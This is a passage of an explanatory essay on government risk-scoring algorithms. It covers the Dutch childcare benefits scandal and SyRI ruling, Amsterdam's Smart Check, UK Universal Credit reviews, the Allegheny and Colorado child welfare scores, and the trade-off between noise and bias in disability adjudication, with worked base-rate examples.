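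For years the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, agreed with the department that the law left no room for a smaller demand. It reversed itself on October 23, 2019, and held that the department could set a proportionate amount. Until then, a parent could receive notice, appeal to an independent court, prove that she had been honest, and still owe the full amount, because honesty did not matter under the rule.

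### The model, the law and the officials

Changing one cause at a time helps separate their effects. If the department had removed nationality from the model, it would have reviewed fewer foreign parents, but any mother it selected with a €300 gap in her receipts would still have owed €10,000. If it had kept the model and dropped the repayment rule, foreign parents would still have faced more reviews than Dutch parents. That is discrimination, and it takes up people's time and worries them, but the mother in the example would have owed €250.

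Officials made things worse in ways that neither the model nor the law required. They stopped payments before checking individual cases and often did not tell parents which document was missing. They also refused payment plans to parents they classified as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

In November 2026, The Hague District Court described the effect on one family. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the department reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It offset the debts against the mother's rent and health benefits. In 2017 it seized part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. She said she lost her home twice, and the state did not dispute this. The court held the state liable to her three children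 as well, because the state had taken too little account of their interests. It called the case exceptional.

These debts were therefore large mostly because of the repayment rule, and much of the damage they did came from the officials' conduct. The model helped determine who was at risk. It is hard to measure how much of the harm the model caused, because the agency investigations also led to demands for repayment, and the compensation scheme covers problems that go back to 2005, eight years before the model was introduced.

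### Compensation

About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government web page *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000. The average after a full assessment was €40,400, and the government has reserved €11.7 billion for the whole operation, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Alle aanmeldingen gedupeerden toeslagenschandaal beoordeeld*. Paying every victim that average would take only about €1.7 billion, but the reserve also has to cover debt relief, further damages and the cost of running the scheme.

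The number of real victims may be much lower than 43,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the others, according to a summary of NRC's findings in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, the wrongly paid compensation would total at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back, which would be hard to do without investigating the same parents again.

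Parents who lost a home or a job can claim additional compensation. By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received a payment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Some 9,000 were waiting for a commission that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to faster procedures. The government wants to make every parent an offer by the end of 2027. To meet that deadline, the foundation that handles most of the claims needs to complete 675 a month, but it completes about 300, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At its current pace, it would finish that work around the middle of 2029.

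Courts have struggled to speed this up. In June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual damages had completely stalled, and it stopped imposing daily penalties on the department because these had not led to faster decisions. A lower court refused to follow it, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. The lower court reasoned that parents could not force the department to obey a judgment without a penalty, and it continued to order penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000.

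Money cannot repair some of the damage. Since 2005, courts have placed more than 3,500 children of affected parents in care, and an estimated 5% have returned home, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*. These figures do not show how many of the placements resulted from the debts. Many of the families had hoped for a reassessment of their individual files, but a state commission is examining the placements only in general.

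### The judgment against SyRI

In the same years, the Dutch government used another system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), to look for fraud. It had a legal basis from 2014, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). An agency or city could request a project covering a particular neighbourhood. A central bureau then linked work, tax, benefit, housing, debt and other records, replaced names with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. Analysts at the social affairs ministry reviewed the matches with the real names restored and decided which people to report as worth investigating.

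Civil society organisations sued, and The Hague District Court ruled against the state on February 5, 2020. Dutch courts can test an act of parliament against treaties but not against the Dutch constitution. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague court applied Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only under a law that is clear enough and for a purpose that justifies the interference.

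The judges accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology to do it. But they thought that a government adopting such technology has a special responsibility to balance its benefits against people's privacy, and that this law failed to do so. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not check how the model worked. The law also did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or reported them as a risk, which left them no way to object.

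The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The court also saw a risk that the model would associate poverty or a migrant background with fraud, and because the model was secret, nobody outside the government could find out whether it did. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, had submitted a brief against the system. The American Society of International Law reports that he called the ruling a "clear victory" for people worried about digital welfare systems.

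This protection begins earlier than American due process does. A risk report does not itself take anything away from a person, so in the US it would not generally entitle them to notice or a hearing. The plaintiffs in The Hague won without showing that any report was wrong. But the judgment concerned one law and its lack of safeguards, so the government can still use an algorithm to select people under a more transparent law. The reasoning would not have helped the mother with the missing receipts, because she knew exactly which rule the department had applied.

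### What a flag is worth

Even an open and fairly accurate model will mostly flag people who have done nothing wrong if few people have. Suppose that 500 of a city's 10,000 claimants are overpaid. A model finds 300 of them and wrongly flags 950 others:

| | Overpaid | Paid correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 950 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,550 | 8,750 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

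The model catches 60% of the overpaid claimants and wrongly flags only 10% of the others, but just 24% of its flags are right (300 out of 1,250). If b is the share of claimants who are overpaid (the base rate), s the share of them that the model catches and f the share of correctly paid claimants that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same s and f, the share would fall to about 6% if 1% of claimants were overpaid, and rise to 60% if 20% were.

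Whether 24% is good depends on what the city does next. If it checked 1,250 claimants at random, it would find about 62 who were overpaid, so checking the flagged claimants finds almost five times as many. The 950 wrong flags do little harm if an official checks each file before the city acts, but a great deal if the city stops payments at once. An official who assumed that 80% of the flagged people were cheating would expect to find 1,000 cheats, but only 300 were overpaid, some of them through honest mistakes.

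Fairness is also harder to define when base rates differ between groups. Suppose the claimants live in two districts of 5,000 people, with 400 overpaid in the north and 100 in the south. If the model has the same s and f in both, it finds 240 overpaid people in the north and wrongly flags 460. In the south it finds 60 and wrongly flags 490. This seems fair to correctly paid people, who face the same 10% risk of a flag wherever they live, but 34% of the flags in the north are right and only 11% in the south. The city could raise the threshold in the south until the flags there were right as often, but then correctly paid people in the north would be more likely to face an investigation than those in the south. To know the two base rates, the city would have to investigate some people in both districts at random, because its past investigations may have concentrated on one of them.

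### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a model that would avoid these problems. The model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and identify those that needed a closer look, which caseworkers had been doing themselves. The city hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find more mistakes in the ones it did. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examined the project and published their account in June 2025.

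The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out nationality, gender and age, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic adds to a score. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

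The first version was still biased. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. Other characteristics can indirectly indicate nationality, and the past investigations reflected officials' choices about whom to investigate. To measure the bias, the city focused on the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In the example of the two districts, that share is 9.2% in the north and 9.8% in the south, so the invented model would come close to passing this test.

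The team corrected the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a significant mistake, and more weight to similar cases with a Western applicant. In tests on historical data, wrong flags were then spread about evenly between the two groups.

In 2023 the city ran the new version on about 1,600 live applications over three months. The old bias did not return, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also selected more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding mistakes. The city had therefore achieved none of its aims, and the alderman responsible for welfare, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project that November.

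Some of the apparent bias in the live test could be chance. With 400 people in each of two groups and a true rate of wrong flags of 10% in both, a gap of two or three percentage points would not be unusual. But the city could not have justified using the model on the hope that the bias was chance, and the model's poor results at finding mistakes were reason enough to stop. Dropping it returned the choice to caseworkers, which is fairer only if their errors are spread more evenly than the model's. A city can measure that in the same way.

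### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions reviews claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, on a much larger scale. From 2022 to March 2025 it completed 1,149,940 of these Targeted Case Reviews and found something wrong in 243,600 (21%), including claims it had underpaid, according to its *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). The other 906,000 or so claimants had to send documents and answer questions about a correct claim. Claimants have two weeks to supply the evidence, and the department may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

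The yield of 21% is similar to the 24% in the invented example, but the base rate is very different. The department tested a random sample of claims for its annual statistics and found 24% of them incorrect, while its targeted reviews in the same year found 20%, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). On these figures, targeting did no better than choosing claims at random. The department says the two numbers aren't comparable because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, while the reviews look for larger ones. That objection is reasonable, but it means the published yield can't show whether the targeting works. The yield has also fallen every year, from 32% to 24% to 20%. One likely reason is that the department started with the claims it thought riskiest. Another is that the share of Universal Credit spending it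 overpaid dropped from 12.4% to 9.7% in the last of those years.

The reviews may still save more than they cost. Over the three years they cost about £358 million, or about £311 per review, and the department estimates that they saved £581 million. These figures leave out the time and anxiety of the people whose claims were correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 reviewed claimants and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process.

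Until recently, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used simple rules or random selection to choose which claims to review. In November 2026 it disclosed that it was testing a machine learning model to choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said that staff would still make all the decisions and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Some of the selection criteria will stay confidential, for much the same reason the Dutch state gave in the SyRI case.

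The announcement came weeks after a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023. The department replied on October 22 that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The reply can be consistent with the announcement because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, and the agent who carries it out decides whether to refer the claim to the counter-fraud team, though a claimant asked for bank statements is unlikely to see much difference.

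Since 2022 the department has used such a model to flag requests for an advance, a loan against a claimant's first payment. The National Audit Office reports that the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud risk. Caseworkers receive its referrals mixed with a control group and without risk scores, a safeguard against automation bias that the Dutch childcare system lacked. The department also compares how often the model refers each group with how often those referrals turn out to be right. By that standard the invented model above would be unfair to the southern district, because it flags people there almost as often as in the north (11% against 14%) but is right about a third as often. The department's model failed in a similar way for claimants aged 45 and over and for people who are not UK nationals.

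The department concluded that it was still reasonable to use the model, partly because the median delay for a flagged request was one day. It could not test for bias by disability, race or sex because too few claimants had answered its voluntary questions about them.

The new trial can improve on the old reviews if the department reviews three groups of claims in the same months: some chosen by the model, some by the existing rules and some at random. If agents did not know which group a claim came from and counted errors the same way for all three, the results would show whether the model finds more errors than random selection does. The department already reviews some random cases, so the extra cost would be small.

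## The Allegheny child welfare risk score

Child protection hotline staff also have to choose whom to investigate, but they have minutes to decide, and a mistake can leave a child with someone who is hurting them. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a risk score when making this choice. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) uses county records to estimate how likely a child is to end up in foster care. The county has shared its data with outside researchers, who therefore know much more about this tool than about the Dutch childcare model.

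### From a phone call to a score

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old, Maya, keeps coming to school hungry. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, whatever the score, but lets it choose whether to investigate reports of neglect, such as this one, and of truancy or a parent's drug use. These discretionary reports made up about 82% of the total after the county began using the tool, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

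The call screener questions the teacher, looks the family up in the county's records and rates Maya's risk and safety before running the tool. A supervisor then reads the report, sees the score and decides whether to send an investigator. This order gives some protection against automation bias, because the screener forms a view before seeing the score.

The records come from a data warehouse that covered 29 human service programs when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) described it. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*, explain how the team that built the tool used them. It had 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each report, with more than 800 variables about the child and everyone else named. These covered earlier reports, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation, and mental health and addiction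 treatment. The first model used 71 of them in a logistic regression:

p̂ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₇₁x₇₁))

Each x is a fact from the records, such as the number of earlier reports, and each w is a weight that the model learned from past cases. The model does not use what the teacher said about Maya. The result, p̂, is the estimated probability that the county will remove the child from home within two years if it investigates.

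The team converted the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of cases. A child who scores 20 is therefore among the 5% at highest risk, but is not certain to be removed. In a similar tool in Colorado, a 20 stood for a 48% chance of removal, a 15 for 14% and a 1 for less than 0.5%.

The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If Maya scored 6 and her baby brother 18, the screen showed 18. A removal score of 18 or more for any child marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", although a supervisor could still decline to investigate. County leaders never supported the second model, and a county review found that a repeat report was a poor indicator that the first had deserved an investigation.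 Version 2 replaced the original in December 2018, according to Allegheny County (2019). It dropped public benefits as an input and added birth records.

Showing the highest score among a family's children makes sense if an investigator will visit the whole household, but it tends to give larger families higher scores. If three siblings each had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, the family's chance would be 39%. The real effect is smaller because siblings usually have similar scores. In a 2023 analysis of the tool, the American Civil Liberties Union treated such design choices as policy decisions. That seems right, since a written rule making larger families easier to investigate would have attracted comment.

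### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county has no complete record of which children suffer abuse, so the model could not learn to predict abuse itself. The designers had it predict removal from the home instead, because the county always knows when a removal happens, removal usually indicates severe maltreatment, and call screeners do not decide it. The last reason matters because, if the model had predicted whether staff would confirm a report, staff who saw a high score might have confirmed more reports and made the model look accurate.

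Removal still depends on what other people in the same system do. If they remove Black children more readily than white children in equal danger, the model will learn that difference as risk. Chouldechova and colleagues recreated the first model and found that the county had removed 50% of the Black children who scored 20 but 30% of the white children with that score. The score may understate the danger to Black children, or the county may be quicker to remove them. Removal data cannot show which is true. The team considered recalibrating the scores by race, which would correct an error in the first case but build in discrimination in the second.

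Poor families also leave more records. Suppose Maya's mother once had addiction treatment through a county program, and her classmate Owen's mother had the same treatment privately. The tool can raise Maya's score for the treatment but not Owen's. If a neighbour then reports that Owen spent the night alone, his score will still be low, because the tool ignores the allegation. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes the related problem that workers judge whether a child is safe now, while the tool predicts whether the child will enter foster care within two years.

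The best evidence for the designers' choice to predict removal comes from the Colorado tool, which predicts the same outcome. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, compared its scores with hospital records that the developers had never had. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that doctors associate with maltreatment, across racial and income groups. So a removal score does reflect the risk of harm, though it may also reflect some of the agency's habits. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which obscures the difference between removal and harm.

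The model is moderately accurate at predicting removal. If the county flagged the riskiest 25% of cases, the recreated version would catch 54% of the children it later removed and wrongly flag 20% of the others. Because the county removed only 13% of the children it investigated, about 29% of the flags would be right. Most flags in the invented Dutch city were wrong for the same reason. The designers originally reported better accuracy, but later found that they had tested the model partly on siblings of children in the training data, which made the test too easy.

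### When the score was wrong

For part of the tool's first 17 months, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores screeners saw with the scores that correct data would have produced, using 11,802 reports that staff could choose whether to investigate.

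The county investigated about 45% of such reports both before and after it adopted the tool, but it chose different ones. Among cases the model would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Staff did not always follow the score. Among families with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests the screeners had noticed real problems.

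Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and a score that is too high can send an investigator to a blameless family. Staff investigated 66% of the families that the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of the families that it marked by mistake. Some of the families marked by mistake had correct scores just below 18 and may have deserved a visit anyway.

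De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the successes: staff could still see the underlying records, and they had learned the job without a score. The second advantage may not last, since Cheng and Chouldechova found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than those who had made these decisions before it existed.

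### Race, with and without the workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had simply followed the score, the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points when staff used the score as advice. The county then told them that an identifier in their data sometimes mixed up different children, and sent a corrected file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with that file in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row below comes from their counts of mandatory cases.

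| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, 18 and above | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding still held, because the score alone would have produced a wider gap than the staff did at either threshold. But the staff's gap was almost the same before they had a score, so the tool changed it very little. The county also never proposed to let the score decide, so the comparison is useful mostly as a warning to an agency that might consider doing so.

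The score alone predicted outcomes better than staff did in the old data (51.0% against 46.5%) but slightly worse in the new data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also doubted that a child's removal from home was a fair test of staff, who were trying to judge something else. In GroupLens' summary of the same title (2022), a worker says that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

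The county's later evaluation, by researchers at Stanford, is more favourable. It found that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32% and the gap in removals within six months had disappeared, though the county's summary doesn't mark either result as statistically significant. The summary also cites a separate study of the county that found a 46% reduction in the investigation gap. These findings conflict with the 9% reduction that the table implies (from 7.8 points to 7.1). The Stanford team compared 2015–16 with October 2019 to March 2021. By then the county had a new version of the tool, the pandemic had begun and other policies had changed. Investigators opened 20% fewer cases after optional investigations, but they also opened 18.4% fewer after mandatory ones, where the score played no part.

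### The Colorado trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. Grimon and Mills ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children and a tool from the same designers. Each weekday morning, teams of about five people discussed the new reports. The software made the score available for a random set of households and withheld it for the rest, and households kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

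The trial measured harm using statewide hospital records. Children in the control group averaged 0.17 later admissions with an injury. Access to the score reduced this by about 0.03, or 21%, roughly one fewer admission for every 30 children, though chance could still explain the result (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit gave somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.046).

The teams did not investigate more families, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before. In Allegheny, staff did shift towards high scores, and the difference is probably because Colorado had no mandatory flag. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes give some support for this, but it is harder to establish than the effect on hospital visits.

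The racial results are less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities between disadvantaged and other children. The February 2026 version withdraws that claim because of an error in the statistical test. The estimated reductions are still 50% to 80%, but they are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The county's evaluation summary, which predates the correction, lists the trial's effect on hospital disparities as significant.

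The trial is part of a research program led by the tool's designers, which is a reason for caution. But Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance, and the outcome data came from hospitals, not the agency.

### Does a family have a right to see the score?

The due process objection is that a family does not learn its score, cannot correct the records behind it, and has no hearing before the investigator arrives. A supervisor can overrule the tool, but does so without hearing from the family.

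The usual reply is that an investigation, like the Dutch risk reports, is not yet a deprivation. In Pennsylvania, the investigations the score influences cannot put a parent on the state's register of child abusers, and the score plays no part once an investigation begins. If the county later tries to remove the child, the parents' constitutional right to care for the child applies, and they can dispute the evidence in court.

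This reply is sound as an argument against a prior hearing. Under *Mathews*, the cost C would include the danger to a child who waits weeks for the hearing and the chance for an abusive parent to coach the child beforehand. Few people who care about contestability would want a prior hearing in these cases.

But Grimon and Mills describe investigations as sometimes intrusive and traumatic, and the Allegheny tool's documentation, which Cheng and colleagues quote, acknowledges "some potentially deleterious effects on families". An investigation also leaves a record. In Colorado, most of the tool's predictive power came from a household's past involvement with child protection. Suppose the county has attached another man's jail record to Maya's father. The error raises her score, the higher score contributes to a decision to investigate, and the investigation raises her score the next time someone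 calls, even if the investigator found nothing.

The county could break this loop without endangering anyone. After closing a case, it could send the parents the records the tool used about them and let them dispute any errors. It would have to leave out other people's treatment records, since the tool draws on everyone named in a report. This would cost the county little, but a court would probably not order this step unless it treated the investigation or the lasting record as a deprivation. As with the overpayments in Colorado's benefits software, the county would still need testing to find errors that lower a score, such as the zeros in the first version.

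Families had no more rights before the county adopted the tool. Staff often decided without speaking to the family, and Chouldechova and colleagues report that a father's criminal record might settle one case while staff ignored the same information in another. When the county reviewed cases that had ended badly, it found that staff had dismissed several earlier calls about the same child, each time for a defensible reason. A family has no way to dispute the weight that a screener privately gave to an old jail term. A score at least has a list of inputs that the county could disclose. The objection is therefore a better argument for disclosing the records in every case than for getting rid of the score.

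Abandoning prediction would not spare most families an unnecessary visit. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every abuse report. The state had 39,486 reports in 2025, and investigators substantiated 11.6% of them, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Human Services' *Shapiro Administration Continues to Support Child Welfare System and Keep Kids Safe*.

Parents whose child is taken away can sue, though the lawsuit may not address the score. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have intellectual disabilities, sued Allegheny County in federal court in 2024 after a medical professional reported them because their baby would not take her bottle. They allege that the county took their parental rights because of their disabilities. A judge has refused to dismiss the suit, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*. The article is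 about the caseworkers and supervisors and does not mention the tool.

### Tools dropped and tools planned

The county's general defence is that the score supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The evidence mostly bears this out, although the mandatory flag clearly changed what staff did. The county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The reversal in Stapleton and colleagues' results suggests that claims about the tool's accuracy deserve less confidence than the review gave them.

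By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Some places that tried such tools have dropped them. Oregon stopped using its own tool in 2022. Illinois and Los Angeles County both dropped private companies' products after brief trials, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to high error rates and secrecy. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), part of a newsletter series critical of these tools, collects figures on both products from press and county reports. The Illinois software gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% probability of death or serious injury but failed to identify children who did die. The Los Angeles pilot produced 171 correct warnings and 3,829 false alarms, an accuracy of about 4% among the cases it flagged. Los Angeles later worked with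 Allegheny's designers on a new model, and the newsletter reports that the county decided in 2024 to adopt a model permanently after a pilot.

In October 2026, Allegheny's web page still described its tool as in use. Project Milk Carton's first instalment (2026) describes a $6 million federal program that would give up to ten state, territorial or tribal agencies between $400,000 and $600,000 each to pilot predictive analytics, including during hotline intake. Applications closed in July 2026, and two more rounds will follow in 2027 and 2028. If the agencies that win grants withheld the score from a random set of households, as the Colorado county did, their combined results might include enough Black children to settle the question that 170 were too few to settle. The newsletter also reports that a federal inquiry into whether the Allegheny tool discriminates against disabled people has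 been open since 2022, with no published findings.

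## Disability claims and the case for algorithmic consistency

Allegheny County's hotline staff did not always give the same fact the same weight in every case. Disability benefits show how large such inconsistencies can get, because many judges apply one legal standard to similar claims. Scholars who think software can treat people more fairly than officials do often cite disability claims as an example.

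### How much depends on the judge

The Social Security Administration pays disability benefits to people who cannot work because of an illness or injury. A state office decides the claim first and reconsiders it if the claimant asks. Claimants who still disagree can have a hearing before one of roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, who consider the evidence anew. They can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and after that to federal court. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, put the value of a successful claim at around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health insurance.

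*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) cites a 2011 study of one hearing office, where the fifteen most active judges granted from under 10% to over 90% of disability claims. Asylum decisions vary similarly. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while a colleague in the same building granted it to 88%.

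Some of this could come from differences in the cases, but judges in one office who hear hundreds of claims should get a fairly similar mix. Suppose that two judges do, and that one grants a share g₁ of claims and the other a share g₂. Even if they agree as often as those rates allow, they would decide a share |g₁ − g₂| of the claims differently, and one of them must be wrong each time. So

their average error rate ≥ |g₁ − g₂| ÷ 2

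If two judges hear similar claims and one grants 30% while the other grants 70%, their average error rate is at least 20%. If they grant 10% and 90%, it is at least 40%. These minimums assume that every claim has one right answer. If some claims are borderline, neither judge is wrong about them, but a $270,000 award still depends on which judge the claimant gets.

Agencies have tried to fix this with quality checks, but at least one such program did not work when tested. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, picked draft decisions at random and had a select group of attorneys correct the legal errors before the decisions went out. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2020) compared the outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed decisions using data on more than 500,000 cases. Because the selection was random, any later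 difference between the groups would have been due to the review. The reviewed cases fared no better, though the program was meant to reduce appeals and the number of cases that courts sent back. David Ames, who had once run the office that did the reviews, and his colleagues concluded that the board had used the program mainly to give Congress an appearance of accuracy.

### The grid

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, led a study in 1978 that found wide differences between Social Security judges and attributed them to subjective factors. In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that an agency with so many claims does justice mainly through good management, meaning clear rules, training and regular checks on samples of decisions. Court-like hearings help only the people who ask for them. In *The New Due Process* (2027), Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer argue that due process itself should include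 this kind of management.

The agency took a step in this direction in 1978 with its medical-vocational guidelines, known as the grid. Until then, judges often relied on vocational experts to say whether a claimant could do some other job. The grid replaced much of that testimony with tables. For someone who can read, has a limited education and has done only unskilled work, the tables gave these results:

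| Hardest work the person can still do | Under 50 | 50 to 54 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Not disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| Light | Not disabled | Not disabled | Disabled |

Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back and high blood pressure, lost her claim under the grid. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency should have named specific jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency may use rulemaking to settle questions that do not depend on the individual, such as which jobs exist in the national economy. The judge still had to assess Campbell's own abilities, and she could argue that the grid did not fit her case.

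Like the Arkansas formula, the grid has thresholds. It can produce a denial at 54 and an approval at 55 even if the claimant's health has not changed. To soften this, the agency's regulations bar officials from applying the age groups mechanically to people within a few months of the next group.

The grid also left judges most of their room to disagree, and the judges in the 2011 study had all been using it. For a 52-year-old, the result depends on whether she can do light work or only sedentary work, which the judge decides from medical records and testimony. Two judges who apply the grid correctly can therefore still reach opposite results.

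### The argument for consistency

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies can use machine learning for many decisions without violating existing constitutional or administrative law. Coglianese later compared a validated algorithm to a thermometer. An official who fines a food company for storing perishables at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. Coglianese also expects automated systems to do well under the *Mathews* test, because they could reduce both errors and costs.

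Coglianese and Alicia Lai added in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-making is also a kind of algorithm, and often a worse one. People get tired, unknowingly favour some groups and cannot always explain their decisions. An agency should therefore compare software with the officials it actually has. Cass Sunstein, in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), stressed that an algorithm always gives the same answer for the same facts.

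Sunstein's point has a mathematical form, which he set out with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony in *Noise* (2021). Write the error in one case as

e = b + ε

Here b is the bias, meaning the average error, and ε is a random part that averages zero and has standard deviation s, the noise. If we square the errors, so that large ones count for more, and average them over many cases, the cross term 2bε drops out:

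total error = b² + s²

Suppose officials rate disability on a scale from 0 to 100 with a bias of 0 and a noise of 10. Their total error is 100. An algorithm with a bias of 6 and no noise has a total error of 36, so it is better by this measure even though every rating is off by 6 points.

The argument is stronger if the agency checks for errors. If officials re-rate 100 of the algorithm's cases, their random errors largely cancel out, and the agency can estimate the algorithm's bias to within about 1 point (10 ÷ √100). It can then add 6 points to every rating and cut the total error to about 1. No single adjustment would correct the officials' ratings in this way. Averaging three officials' independent ratings of every claim would reduce their total error to 33, slightly below the uncorrected algorithm's, but would take three times the labour. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026)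 similarly argues that an agency that decided cases with one or a few AI systems could evaluate and correct them more rigorously than it can a large staff.

### When every error runs one way

Suppose 10,000 people all deserve a rating of 50 and each point is worth $20 a month. The officials rate half of them at 40 and half at 60, so 5,000 people lose $200 a month and 5,000 gain $200. The algorithm rates everybody at 44. Each person loses only $120 a month, but the government now underpays by $1.2 million a month in total, and it has no budgetary reason to look for the mistake.

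Appeals also work differently when software decides the rating. Someone whom one official rated at 40 has an even chance of getting a 60 from a second official. Someone whom the software rated at 44 will get 44 again if the appeal runs the same software on the same facts. So a person's best protection against a biased algorithm is an official who can reach a different result.

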